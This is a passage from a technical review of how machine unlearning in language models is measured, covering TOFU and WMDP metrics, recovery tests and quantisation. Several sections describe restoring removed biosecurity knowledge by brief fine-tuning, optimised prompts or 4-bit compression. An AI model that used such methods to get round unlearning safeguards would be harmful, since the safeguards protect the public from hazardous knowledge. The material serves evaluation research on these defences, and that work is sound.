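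One TOFU question asks in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books. According to the training data, the answer is English. Four unlearned models might reply as follows:

| Reply | Behaves like the retain model? | Unable to give the answer? | Declines to give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She writes mostly in Mandarin." | Yes, if the retain model guesses this about as often | Perhaps, but another wording might still produce "English" | No |
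| "I don't know." | No, if the retain model would guess | Unknown | Yes |
| One word repeated many times | No | Unknown, since the model may be too damaged to answer anything | No |
| "She mainly writes in English." | Only if the retain model guesses English as often | No | No |

English is an easy guess, so evaluators cannot tell from one reply whether the model remembers the author. They need to ask many questions and know how often the retain model guesses right.

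The first two outcomes can conflict. If a model assigns the true answer a far lower probability than the retain model does, it has clearly been altered in some way, and an outsider may be able to work out whose data it once held. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU with this in mind. One of them, GradDiff, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It scored 0.97 on a scale where higher means more forgotten. The retain model scored only 0.31, because general knowledge of language lets any model predict much of an answer.

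GradDiff ranked first of the eight methods when the overall score combined forgetting with general ability. It ranked last when the score also included privacy, which measures how closely a model resembles the retain model under membership inference tests. These tests use a model's confidence to estimate whether a text was in its training data. When the score left out privacy, at least four of the eight methods outscored the retain model itself, so the score rewarded models for going past the goal of matching it.

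### Probability, word overlap and the truth ratio

Three metrics dominate work on TOFU. Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the exact reference answer. ROUGE-L measures how many words the model's reply shares with the reference answer in the same order. The truth ratio compares a reworded correct answer with a similar but false one, and Dorna and colleagues compute it as

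truth ratio = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(false))

If the two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. It stays at 0.75 if unlearning makes both answers a thousand times less likely, so merely suppressing the topic does not lower it.

Papers use the name "truth ratio" for different formulas. According to Dorna and colleagues, the original TOFU version divides the smaller of the two answers' probabilities by the larger, so it is close to 1 when the model has no preference and falls when the model prefers either answer. A truth ratio of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the formula.

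All three metrics can indicate success while the model still gives away the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used NPO to make Llama-3.2-1B forget 10% of the TOFU authors, then asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The model had originally replied that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, it replied, "She mainly writes in English." Yet the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20, and the team's version of the truth ratio from 0.63 to 0.34.

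The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so when training makes one wording less likely, others become more likely. Li, Wang and colleagues sampled replies from the original model and found that the most likely replies were also the closest in meaning to the target answer. NPO moved probability towards these replies and kept it there throughout training. The Hsiao Yun-Hwa case alone could be a lucky guess, but the team also found that NPO's replies were considerably closer in meaning to the original answers than those of a model retrained without the forget set.

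Gradient ascent failed in another way. When the team asked what another invented author's parents did for a living, the model wrote "always" over and over, and all three metrics gave 0.00, the best possible score. The classifiers in the detoxification study also gave good scores to meaningless text.

ROUGE can also make a model seem to remember a fact it has forgotten. TOFU's reference answers are full sentences, and much of each sentence has nothing to do with the fact being tested. If a model wrongly replied that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in Mandarin to reach a global audience, its answer would match all but one word of the reference and score far higher than the correct "She mainly writes in English."

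### Correct answers in the wrong language

Word overlap also depends on the model replying in the language of the question. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people and wrote seven questions in five languages about each person, covering topics such as religion and education. They trained Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B until both answered nearly every question correctly, then applied unlearning to some of the people using only the English questions.

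On the English questions about those people, ROUGE-L was 0.87 for Llama 2 and 0.00 for Qwen2. Qwen2 scored zero because it answered in Chinese, not because it had forgotten everything. A judge model that compared meanings across languages rated 43% of its answers as still correct, the same share as for Llama 2. In a similar experiment with a different set of languages, Llama-3.1-8B answered English questions in Spanish.

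Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model with closely linked representations of two languages can make the English words less likely by switching to the other language. Llama 2 has little ability in languages other than English, so it cannot do this. The switching almost disappeared when the team applied unlearning in all five languages, and it did not occur in models trained on the facts only in English.

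The forget set was tiny. The exact-match and judge scores are all multiples of one fourteenth, so it probably contained two people with seven questions each. Some answers are also easy to guess, since gender has two possible values and religion has three. Guessing at random among the listed values would give about 20% correct, so a score of 43% is only about three answers better than chance. ROUGE clearly failed, however, because Qwen2 also scored 0.00 on ROUGE for the people it was supposed to remember, while the judge marked 90% of those answers correct. A retain score of zero should alert researchers to this problem, provided they report it.

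### Multiple choice and open questions

An unlearned model that scores near 25% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions may have lost the knowledge, but it may also have lost the ability to choose, or to write at all. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested twelve methods on the biosecurity part of WMDP with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using both multiple choice and open questions. For the open questions, a classifier decided whether the model's reply implied the correct answer. This was true of 70% of replies before unlearning and of the following percentages afterwards:

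| Approach | Replies that still imply the correct answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Push output probabilities away from the original model's | GradDiff 3, NPO 2, SimNPO 0, NPO+SAM 0, NPO+IRM 0 |
| Disrupt internal activations | RMU 16, RR 18, RMU+LAT 21, TAR 0 |
| Train the model to refuse | ELM 38, DPO 24, IDK+AP 7 |

A larger classifier and a language model acting as judge gave similar results, so the choice of judge matters little here.

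The ranking of methods partly changes between the two formats. NPO and RMU scored almost the same on multiple choice, at 28% and 27%, but differed widely on open questions, at 2% and 16%. The refusal methods did worst on multiple choice, but one of them, IDK+AP, beat RMU and two related methods on open questions. (DPO is the best refusal method on open questions according to the paper's text, but IDK+AP is the best in its table.) The methods in the first row generally did well in both formats.

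The unlearned models' low scores on open questions are partly a sign of damage. For one question about the risks of synthesising viruses, both NPO and RMU changed the model's choice from the correct option to the same wrong one. Without options to choose from, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model wrote an incoherent sentence. Fan and colleagues also found that NPO had pushed the scores for all four multiple-choice options down to similarly low values, whereas RMU had mostly changed their order. RMU had the best overall rank once the team took general ability into account in both formats.

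When they repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, only part of the result transferred. NPO again damaged the model, which solved none of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 90% after RMU, although scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU were close, at 72% and 76%. But the large difference in forgetting shrank. On open questions, 28% of replies after NPO and 34% after RMU still implied the correct answer. NPO's near-perfect 2% was therefore specific to Llama-3-8B-Instruct or to the settings used there, and testing that model alone would have exaggerated NPO's advantage over RMU.

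### How researchers test a metric

If metrics disagree, researchers need a way to tell which to trust. Dorna and colleagues trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, controlling which facts each one learned. Thirty learned the facts about the TOFU authors in the forget set, from the original questions, rewordings or biographies. The other thirty never saw those facts. Some trained on the same questions with wrong answers, and others on biographies of real celebrities. A good metric should give higher scores to the models that learned the facts.

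The team calls this property faithfulness and measures it with AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the share of all pairs, each made up of one model with the knowledge and one without, in which the model with the knowledge scores higher. Suppose a metric gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three models that know the facts, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three that do not. There are nine pairs:

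- 0.9 is higher than all three scores on the other side, which makes three correct pairs.
- 0.7 is also higher than all three, which makes three more.
- 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but not 0.5, which makes two.

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Ties count as half, so a metric that gives every model the same score gets 0.5, the same as chance. A high AUC does not guarantee a good pass mark. In this example, any pass mark puts at least one of the six models on the wrong side.

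Of the twelve metrics in the test, the truth ratio had the highest faithfulness, 0.95. The probability of a reworded correct answer had the lowest, 0.71. ROUGE scored 0.79, so it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order.

Faithfulness is a limited test because none of the 60 models had gone through unlearning. A metric may separate models that learned a fact from models that never did, but still fail on a model that has learned to avoid one particular wording. For example, the truth ratio nearly halved in the Hsiao Yun-Hwa case, although the model still gave the answer.

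Dorna and colleagues therefore also measured stability, using about 400 models unlearned with eight methods. They compressed each model's weights and, separately, trained it briefly on the forget set again. Compression adds no knowledge, so a reliable metric should not show more knowledge afterward. After the retraining, the metric should not rise faster for the unlearned model than for the retain model, which is learning the facts for the first time. Each metric's overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and stability, which is high only if both are high.

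Extraction strength scored highest, at 0.85. It measures how little of the answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If a model must be given the first four tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Exact memorisation came second. It is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when the evaluator supplies the earlier ones. Supplying those tokens, known as teacher forcing, inflates scores in model editing, but it makes an unlearning test stricter because it helps reveal what the model retains. Min-K++, a form of membership inference, scored lowest, at 0.61.

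### Measuring knowledge inside the model

All twelve of those metrics use the model's output. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, extended the comparison to 20 metrics and added one of their own, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). It relies on activation patching, which means copying hidden states from one model into another while the second one runs. The procedure needs the full model, which knows the forget set, as well as the retain model and the unlearned model:

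1. At one layer, copy the retain model's hidden states into the full model at the positions where it predicts the answer. Record how far the log-probability of the answer falls, and call this drop d₁.
2. Do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states, and call the drop d₂.
3. Divide d₂ by d₁ and limit the result to between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the unlearned model's hidden states carry no more of the answer than the retain model's do.
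4. Repeat this for every layer where d₁ is more than 0.05, and average the results, giving more weight to layers with a larger d₁.

In one case, the answer was "historical fiction" and the model had been unlearned with a method that trains models to prefer "I don't know". At one of the later layers, d₁ was 1.30 and d₂ was 0.30, so the layer had lost only 23% of the knowledge. The score for the whole answer was 0.21, whereas the logit lens, a simpler technique that converts each layer's hidden state directly into word probabilities, gave 0.80. According to Lee and colleagues, unlearning had changed the form of the hidden states so that the logit lens could no longer decode them, but the full model's later layers still could.

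As measured by UDS, a model can also learn to decline questions while keeping almost all the knowledge needed to answer them. A model trained only to output "I don't know" averaged 0.08 over 361 questions, far below 0.77, the threshold that best separated models with the knowledge from models without it. Its average was 0.62 on yes/no questions and 0.03 on questions about people's names.

The table compares the main results of the two studies. Both used Llama-3.2-1B and the same 10% of TOFU.

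| Metric | Faithfulness, 2025 | Overall, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | – | – | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Logit lens | – | – | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CKA | – | – | 0.65 | 0.05 |

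Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the worst of the 20 metrics, measures how similar two models' activations are overall. It failed because unlearning can rearrange the activations without removing any knowledge.

The truth ratio and ROUGE did worse mainly on the retraining test, where the truth ratio's score fell from 0.43 to 0.23 and ROUGE's from 0.48 to 0.20. Their compression scores did not fall. Lee and colleagues say ROUGE scored low because unlearned models start to produce the answers again far faster than the retain model learns them.

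The stability scores from the two years are not strictly comparable, because Lee and colleagues also changed the formula. The 2025 formula penalised a metric only for showing more knowledge after compression or retraining than it should. The new one penalises unwarranted changes in either direction. For compression, where m is the score before and m′ the score after, it is

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

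If ROUGE falls from 0.4 to 0.2 because compression has made the model's writing worse, the old formula gives a perfect score and the new one gives 0.67. Among the twelve metrics that both studies tested, the truth ratio fell from third place to ninth, while extraction strength stayed first. The faithfulness of exact memorisation fell from 0.90 to 0.82, which the new formula cannot explain because it is not used to calculate faithfulness. Even the scores given to metrics can therefore change when a second team measures them on the same benchmark and the same type of model.

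UDS performed best in a test run by its inventors, who also introduced the stability formula used in it. Its lead in faithfulness does not depend on that formula, but it is only 0.02 over the truth ratio. Because UDS is capped at 1, a model damaged well beyond the retain model's level gets the same score as a perfectly unlearned one. UDS also needs a retain model to set its scale, though the ranking of 150 unlearned models hardly changed without one.

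Lee and colleagues also ranked the eight unlearning methods from the 2025 study. AltPO, which trains a model to give plausible false answers, came first with a score of 0.78. In 2025 it had scored 0.15, far behind the leader. RMU fell from second place to sixth. The rankings probably changed because the 2025 team chose each method's settings without considering privacy but then included privacy in the final score, while Lee's 2026 team used the same score for both steps. Adding UDS to the privacy score only made NPO and SimNPO swap places.

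### Whether the metrics themselves transfer

Both rankings of metrics come from one model with 1 billion parameters and one benchmark of invented authors. Lee and colleagues also checked UDS on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For models that had never seen half of the forget set, UDS was 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, close to the ideal of 0.5. But all three models belong to the Llama 3 family, and none had gone through unlearning.

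Extraction strength has slightly broader support. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tested metrics on Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B by comparing scores before and after attempts to recover the unlearned knowledge. Extraction strength preserved the ranking of the models most reliably, and ROUGE did worst when the attempt involved further training. However, they had no models whose knowledge was already established to check the metrics against. They also acknowledge that when a score changes after a recovery attempt, it is hard to tell whether the metric or the unlearning method is at fault. The same problem affects the stability scores in the later studies.

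Results differ for models that process both images and text. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 metrics in broadly the same way and found that the best overall was BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases much as ROUGE does. ROUGE had been one of the weaker metrics on Llama-3.2-1B. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the earlier one did not include BLEU and Chen and colleagues do not list extraction strength among their metrics. But the results give no reason to assume that the best metric for one kind of model will be the best for another.

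Researchers cannot easily build the two groups of models for WMDP, for the same reason that they have no retain model. The experiment with people invented in five languages is still the clearest evidence that a metric can fail to transfer. ROUGE scored Llama 2 and Qwen2 very differently, although the judge found the same share of correct answers in both.

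## Tests that try to bring knowledge back

A low score after unlearning may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer uses it. To find out which, researchers run recovery tests, in which they change the prompt or the weights and repeat the questions. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues used RMU to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After brief further training on five examples from the retain set, accuracy rose to 62.4%.

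This result suggests that RMU hid the knowledge without removing it. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) agree that it points to weak unlearning, but they argue that recovery tests often prove less than researchers assume, because a test can teach a model the knowledge it seems to reveal.

### What a test may change

Recovery tests differ in what the tester may change and how much data the tester may use. Both affect how much the model could learn from the test itself.

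| Test | What it may change | Data it uses | What it could teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording or worked examples | The prompt | None, or a few examples | Whatever the examples contain |
| Optimised prompt | Up to 100 tokens before each question | Fewer than ten questions | Whatever fits into those tokens |
| Training on retain-set or unrelated text | The weights | From five examples up to the size of the forget set | Patterns shared with the forget set |
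| Training on the forget set | The weights | Some or all of the forget set | The forgotten facts themselves |
| Compression | The precision of the weights | None, or some general text | Almost nothing |

Different tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared several tests and found that only further training reliably brought knowledge back. Prompts, compression and worked examples all failed on models whose general performance had collapsed, even where further training could still restore it.

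They sort forgetting into four regimes using two drops in score. E is the score on a set of questions, and the relearned model is the unlearned one after brief further training:

Δᵤ = E(original) − E(unlearned)

Δᵣ = E(original) − E(relearned)

Forgetting is catastrophic if Δᵤ is large on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if Δᵣ on the forget set is close to zero.

| | Retained knowledge survives unlearning | Retained knowledge collapses |
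|---|---|---|
| Further training restores the forget set | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Reversible, catastrophic |
| Further training does not restore it | Irreversible, non-catastrophic (the goal) | Irreversible, catastrophic |

After a single request, unlearning in Yi-6B was typically reversible and did not make performance collapse. Sequences of up to 100 requests could make it collapse, and whether further training restored it depended on the method and settings. Xu and colleagues found one case that seemed to achieve the goal of unlearning.

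Their definition of "reversible" is easy to meet, however. In the single-request experiments, they retrained the model on the forget set itself, which would also have improved a model that had never seen those texts. Some methods had also removed very little. Training on random labels, for example, lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to between 77.7% and 74.3%, depending on the learning rate, so a return to about 77% is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Recovery was slower when they retrained on retain-set or unrelated text, as one would expect if training on the forget set teaches the model those texts as well as revealing what it still knew.

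### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that recovered knowledge was never removed has five premises:

1. The original model had the knowledge.
2. The unlearned model no longer showed it.
3. After the recovery test, the model showed it again.
4. The score measures that knowledge, not some other ability.
5. The test did not supply the knowledge.

If all five premises hold, the unlearned weights must still have contained the knowledge. In the RMU experiment, the three accuracy figures support the first three premises, and the dispute is about the other two.

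The fourth premise is doubtful because recovery depends on how researchers score the answer. Feng and colleagues scored the same WMDP questions in two ways. One takes the letter (A, B, C or D) that the model considers most probable, and the other takes the option whose full text has the highest average log-probability per token. Further training brought the letter score back to roughly the original model's level but did not do the same for the text score, particularly in models unlearned with NPO. An optimised prompt raised accuracy to 53.9% when the model only had to pick a letter, but accuracy was 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

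Still, 53.9% is more than twice the rate expected from guessing, and a model cannot reach it just by learning to reply with a letter. It needs either some knowledge of the subject or some pattern that reveals the right option. Given the 26.3%, the model apparently could not put whatever it had into words.

Another of their experiments gave different results for the same models depending on the answer format. For 100 questions in each of WMDP's three subjects, they searched for the shortest added text that would make a model give the correct answer, and counted a success if the text was short enough. When the correct letter had to score higher than only the other three letters, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, both methods lowered the rate a great deal. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered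 the rate in biology and cybersecurity, whereas NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. A paper could therefore present NPO as weak, effective or counterproductive depending on the answer format.

### Models that improve with nothing to recover

To test the fifth premise, Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model that had nothing to recover. It came out before TOFU existed, so it cannot have known TOFU's invented authors. The researchers prepared 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 authors, and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly.

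They attribute the rise to spurious correlations, which are patterns across the whole dataset that help a model guess. For example, an invented author's name may suggest a nationality, which may in turn suggest a language. Phi-1.5 may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. In either case, a tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge.

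With ten questions per author, a random split would put questions about the same person in both the training and held-out sets. The model could then learn real facts about the people in the held-out questions, so the experiment's conclusion depends on the split keeping each author's questions together.

This finding is also hard to apply to the RMU result. Five examples restored Zephyr-7B's score, while the smallest training set for Phi-1.5 had 100. Zephyr-7B's accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, which is about 420 more correct answers out of some 1,300, and five retain-set examples can hardly have contained them. The model could have learned a shortcut that works across the whole question set, but it would then be a coincidence that accuracy stopped just below the original 64.4%, so residual knowledge is the much more likely explanation.

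Recovery tests can also miss knowledge that is still there. Feng and colleagues took one model unlearned on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned on full documents, then trained each further on retain-set material in both formats. Recovery generally took fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An outsider who does not know which format the developer used may pick the wrong one and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. A developer who wants a good result has little reason to test with the matching one. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), citing an earlier review, notes that developers of tamper-resistant models, which are meant to withstand such retraining, have often reported far greater resistance than outside testers found.

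### How much an optimised prompt can carry

Tests that use an optimised prompt may supply information of their own, even though they seem safer than training because they leave the weights alone. A search procedure selects the prompt's tokens because they raise the score. Łucki and colleagues tuned a 100-token prompt on fewer than ten questions. Placing it before each of the roughly 1,300 biosecurity questions raised accuracy to nearly 55%.

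Feng and colleagues estimate whether such a prompt could hold the answers. Choosing one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens:

Needed: 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

Available: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

On these figures, the prompt has just enough room for an answer key. The first figure is too high, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. The information-theoretic minimum is about 0.29 bits per question if 45% of the answers may be wrong, or around 380 bits in total.

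But capacity is only an upper limit. The search procedure used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, and had no access to the answers to the other 1,290. It also favoured prompts that made the unlearned model's internal states resemble the original model's, but that comparison used the same few questions. The model would also have needed a way to look up each answer in a string of tokens, which nobody had trained it to do.

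A prompt could more plausibly supply a general rule, such as choosing the most detailed option. A rule like that takes only a few bits to specify and can help on hundreds of questions, much like the patterns in TOFU.

In a follow-up experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biosecurity test questions until it overfitted. They tuned a prompt on this copy using seven of the questions, then gave the prompt to the ordinary model without this extra training. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 180 more correct answers.

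No one had applied unlearning to this model, so the gain cannot be a sign of failed unlearning. A tester who gets a similar gain from an unlearned model therefore cannot count all of it as recovered knowledge. The prompt may have carried answers from the overfitted copy, or the ordinary model may have known more than 39.9% suggests and the prompt may have helped it choose between options. The team could test this by tuning a second prompt on the ordinary model in the same way. If that prompt worked just as well, the overfitted copy would have contributed nothing.

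### Telling revealing from teaching

The most direct control is to run the same test on a retain model. Suppose a test raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 30% to 62%. If the retain model goes from 30% to 35%, the test explains about 5 points of the gain, and the other 27 must come from what unlearning left behind. If the retain model reaches 60%, the test explains nearly all of the gain. The stability scores for unlearning metrics use the same comparison, but many studies of unlearning methods leave it out.

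Testers should compare the final scores of the unlearned model and the retain model as well as their gains, because unlearning can push a model far below the retain model. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) used gradient ascent to bring Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on TOFU's forget set down to 2.8%. After brief training on 200 general-purpose examples, accuracy rose to 43.6%. The examples had nothing to do with TOFU, so they could not have taught the model about the authors in its questions. The rise could come from hidden knowledge, but it could also come from general language ability, which lets a model predict parts of an answer it has never seen and which gradient ascent may also have suppressed. Without a retain model's score, we can't tell how much of the 43.6% is memory.

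WMDP has no retain model, so testers need a substitute. They can run the test on the original model, as in the Llama experiment, and discount any gain that also appears there. They could also compare individual answers. If old knowledge is returning, the model should get the same questions right as it did before unlearning and repeat many of its old mistakes, whereas a model that has learned a shortcut would get a different set of questions right.

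For verbatim text, the adversarial compression ratio accounts for the prompt's content by dividing the length of a passage by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. If 10 tokens are enough to produce a 40-token passage, the ratio is 4, and the prompt was probably too short to contain the passage. Feng and colleagues recommend it as a one-sided test, in which a high ratio is strong evidence that the text is still in the model but a low one is inconclusive. They also want testers to agree on a limit for how much information a recovery test may supply, although they say nobody yet knows how to measure this well.

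Whether the knowledge is still in the weights matters most when anyone can download the model. Users who can reach the model only through a chat window can't retrain its weights, so a method that fails a retraining test may still be good enough.

### Why compression gives conflicting results

Compression should be the cleanest recovery test because it adds no facts. Quantisation, a common form of compression, rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values so that the model takes up less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, reported that quantisation could undo unlearning. They tested six methods on the MUSE benchmark. The methods that also protected the retain set left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight. Compression to 8 bits changed little.

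They also compressed a retain model, a control that most recovery tests lack. The table shows how well each model answered questions about the news articles in the forget set, measured by word overlap with the correct answers.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Retain model | 33.1 | – | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain set protected | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
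| NPO, retain set protected | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Compression to 4 bits raised the score by 24 points for gradient ascent with protection and by 3 for the retain model, so it revealed knowledge that unlearning had not removed. The model in the last row scored zero, but it had also lost everything it was supposed to keep, so its zeros don't count as a success.

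The explanation lies in the rounding. In a block of weights, the distance between neighbouring values is

Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where N is the number of bits, so the step at 4 bits is 16 times the step at 8 bits. Suppose the steps are 0.02 and 0.00125, and unlearning moves a weight by 0.001. At 4 bits, a move from 0.0030 to 0.0040 disappears because both values round to 0. A move from 0.0095 to 0.0105 survives because it crosses the halfway point, and the weight now rounds to 0.02. If the weights are spread evenly between the halfway points, the share that end up with a new value is the size of the move divided by the step:

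- At 4 bits, 0.001 / 0.02 = 5%.
- At 8 bits, 0.001 / 0.00125 = 80%.

When the unlearned model is quantized to 4 bits, 95% of its weights round to the same values as in the original model, and most of the unlearning is lost. If unlearning moved the weights ten times as far, half of them would round to different values. How much of the unlearning survives therefore depends on how far it moves the weights, which depends on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues note that the MUSE benchmark uses a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and TOFU uses rates as low as 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the original training of Llama-3-8B. Unlearning researchers keep the rate low to avoid damaging the model.

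To test this account, the researchers raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten material. With gradient ascent on the Harry Potter books, this lowered the verbatim recall score at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, almost the same as at full precision. In one variant, however, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

Later studies reached different results on whether compression restores knowledge. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) saw clear recovery on the same news data. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no evident recovery at either 4 or 8 bits with their own unlearning method. Khan and Sohel got both results, depending on how they compressed the model.

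| Study | What the researchers compressed | Forget-set score, full precision | Forget-set score, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and Mehreen | Llama-2-7B after gradient ascent | 24.3 | 49.5 |
| Khan and Sohel | Llama-3-8B-Instruct after gradient ascent, simulated rounding | 2.8 | 26.2 |
| Khan and Sohel | The same method, merged model, real compression | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | Models after KUDA | – | No evident recovery |

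Mishra and Mehreen measured the weights directly and found that unlearning had moved them by 0.00003 on average. The 4-bit rounding step was 0.268, about 9,000 times as large, and at least 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original model. This fits the rounding account, but the exact share may be misleading. Mishra and Mehreen calculated one step for a whole matrix or the whole model, so a single very large weight could make the step coarse for all the others. At 8 bits, about 99% of the weights still matched, yet Zhang and colleagues had seen almost no recovery at that precision.

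In this experiment, compression reversed the damage from unlearning as well as the forgetting. The score on the retain set had fallen to 0.7 during unlearning and rose to 49.0 after rounding to 4 bits.

Khan and Sohel did their unlearning in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. In the simulation they rounded weights in the adapter, while in the real test they merged the adapter into the main weights and then compressed the result with a standard library. Knowledge came back in the simulation but not in the merged model at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the merged model's score rose from 7.0% to 11.0%. They think the 4-bit format shrank the adapter's contribution further. If the adapter also held what the model had learned about TOFU's fictional authors, rounding could have removed those facts along with the unlearning, and a score of 1.4% would not show that the unlearning had survived.

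Their simulation has a more serious problem at 8 bits, where every method scored exactly zero on the forget set. They conclude from this that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but one of the methods, NPO, had not made the model forget. It scored 63.6% at full precision and 61.3% at 4 bits, and finer rounding should not wipe out answers that coarser rounding leaves intact. The simulation used a separate step size for each row of weights at 4 bits but a single step size for all weights at 8 bits, so 8-bit rounding may have been coarser for many weights.

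KUDA's resistance could be another effect of update size. The method changes only one MLP matrix in each of a few layers, and this concentration may move individual weights far enough to survive rounding. KUDA also lowered the model's score on the news articles to 0.26, far below the retain model's 33.3, so a small recovery would still have left the score very low. Fang and colleagues report this result for their own method, so it does not contradict the 2024 finding about gradient ascent and NPO.

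A model can also pass the compression test because it has lost most of the knowledge it was meant to keep. On TOFU, only Khan and Sohel's own method consistently met their standard for forgetting at every precision, and it left the model with about 4.5% accuracy on the retain set. Another method, SalUn, kept far more of that accuracy but met the standard in only one of three runs at its published settings.

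Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report that remaining knowledge rose from 13% to 54% on MUSE's news data. This seems to confirm the 2024 finding but is probably not independent evidence, because their scores for the standard methods match those of Zhang and colleagues to the last decimal and appear to be reused.

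Wang and colleagues suggest instead that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weight space where almost any small shift restores the old behaviour. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding errors would help decide between the two explanations. If Wang and colleagues are right, the noise should bring the knowledge back much as rounding does. If rounding brings it back because the original and unlearned weights round to the same values, random noise should restore much less, because it leaves the difference between the two models in place.

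## Code and architecture: why an editing formula fails on another model

An editing method needs a formula for changing the weights, a program that applies the formula, and a model that fits the formula's assumptions. ROME, a 2022 method for editing single facts, could destroy a model with one edit because its program did not match its formula. AlphaEdit fails on some newer models, and nobody has yet established whether the models' design, the program or the test is responsible.

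### Keys, values and ROME's update

In the lookup-table account of the MLP, the key k is a list of several thousand numbers, and the second matrix, W, turns it into a value, v = Wk. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this account. In one, each neuron has its own key and its own stored value. In the other, which ROME uses, the key is the layer's whole list of activations, and W assigns a value to every possible key. In the second version, facts have no slots of their own, so changing W for one key also changes the values of any overlapping keys.

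ROME first records the key k that the model produces for the subject of the fact, such as the Space Needle. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. Finally, it changes W so that k retrieves v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible. This last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The first bracket is the required change in the value, and the rest of the formula sets the share of that change applied to each key. For any key q, the share is (C⁻¹k)ᵀq divided by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. This equals 1 when q = k, so the edited model retrieves exactly v* for k.

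The covariance term C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys that the model produces on a large sample of ordinary text. It measures how heavily those keys use each direction. Suppose each key has only two numbers, ordinary text uses the first direction 100 times as heavily as the second, and the key to edit is (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k is (0.01, 1) and the denominator is 1.01. The key (1, 0) receives 0.01/1.01 of the change, or about 1%, compared with 50% without the covariance term.

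Suresh and Hariharan omit this term when they state ROME's formula, and write that the method has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. The omission does not affect their AlphaEdit results, which they produced with the official code.

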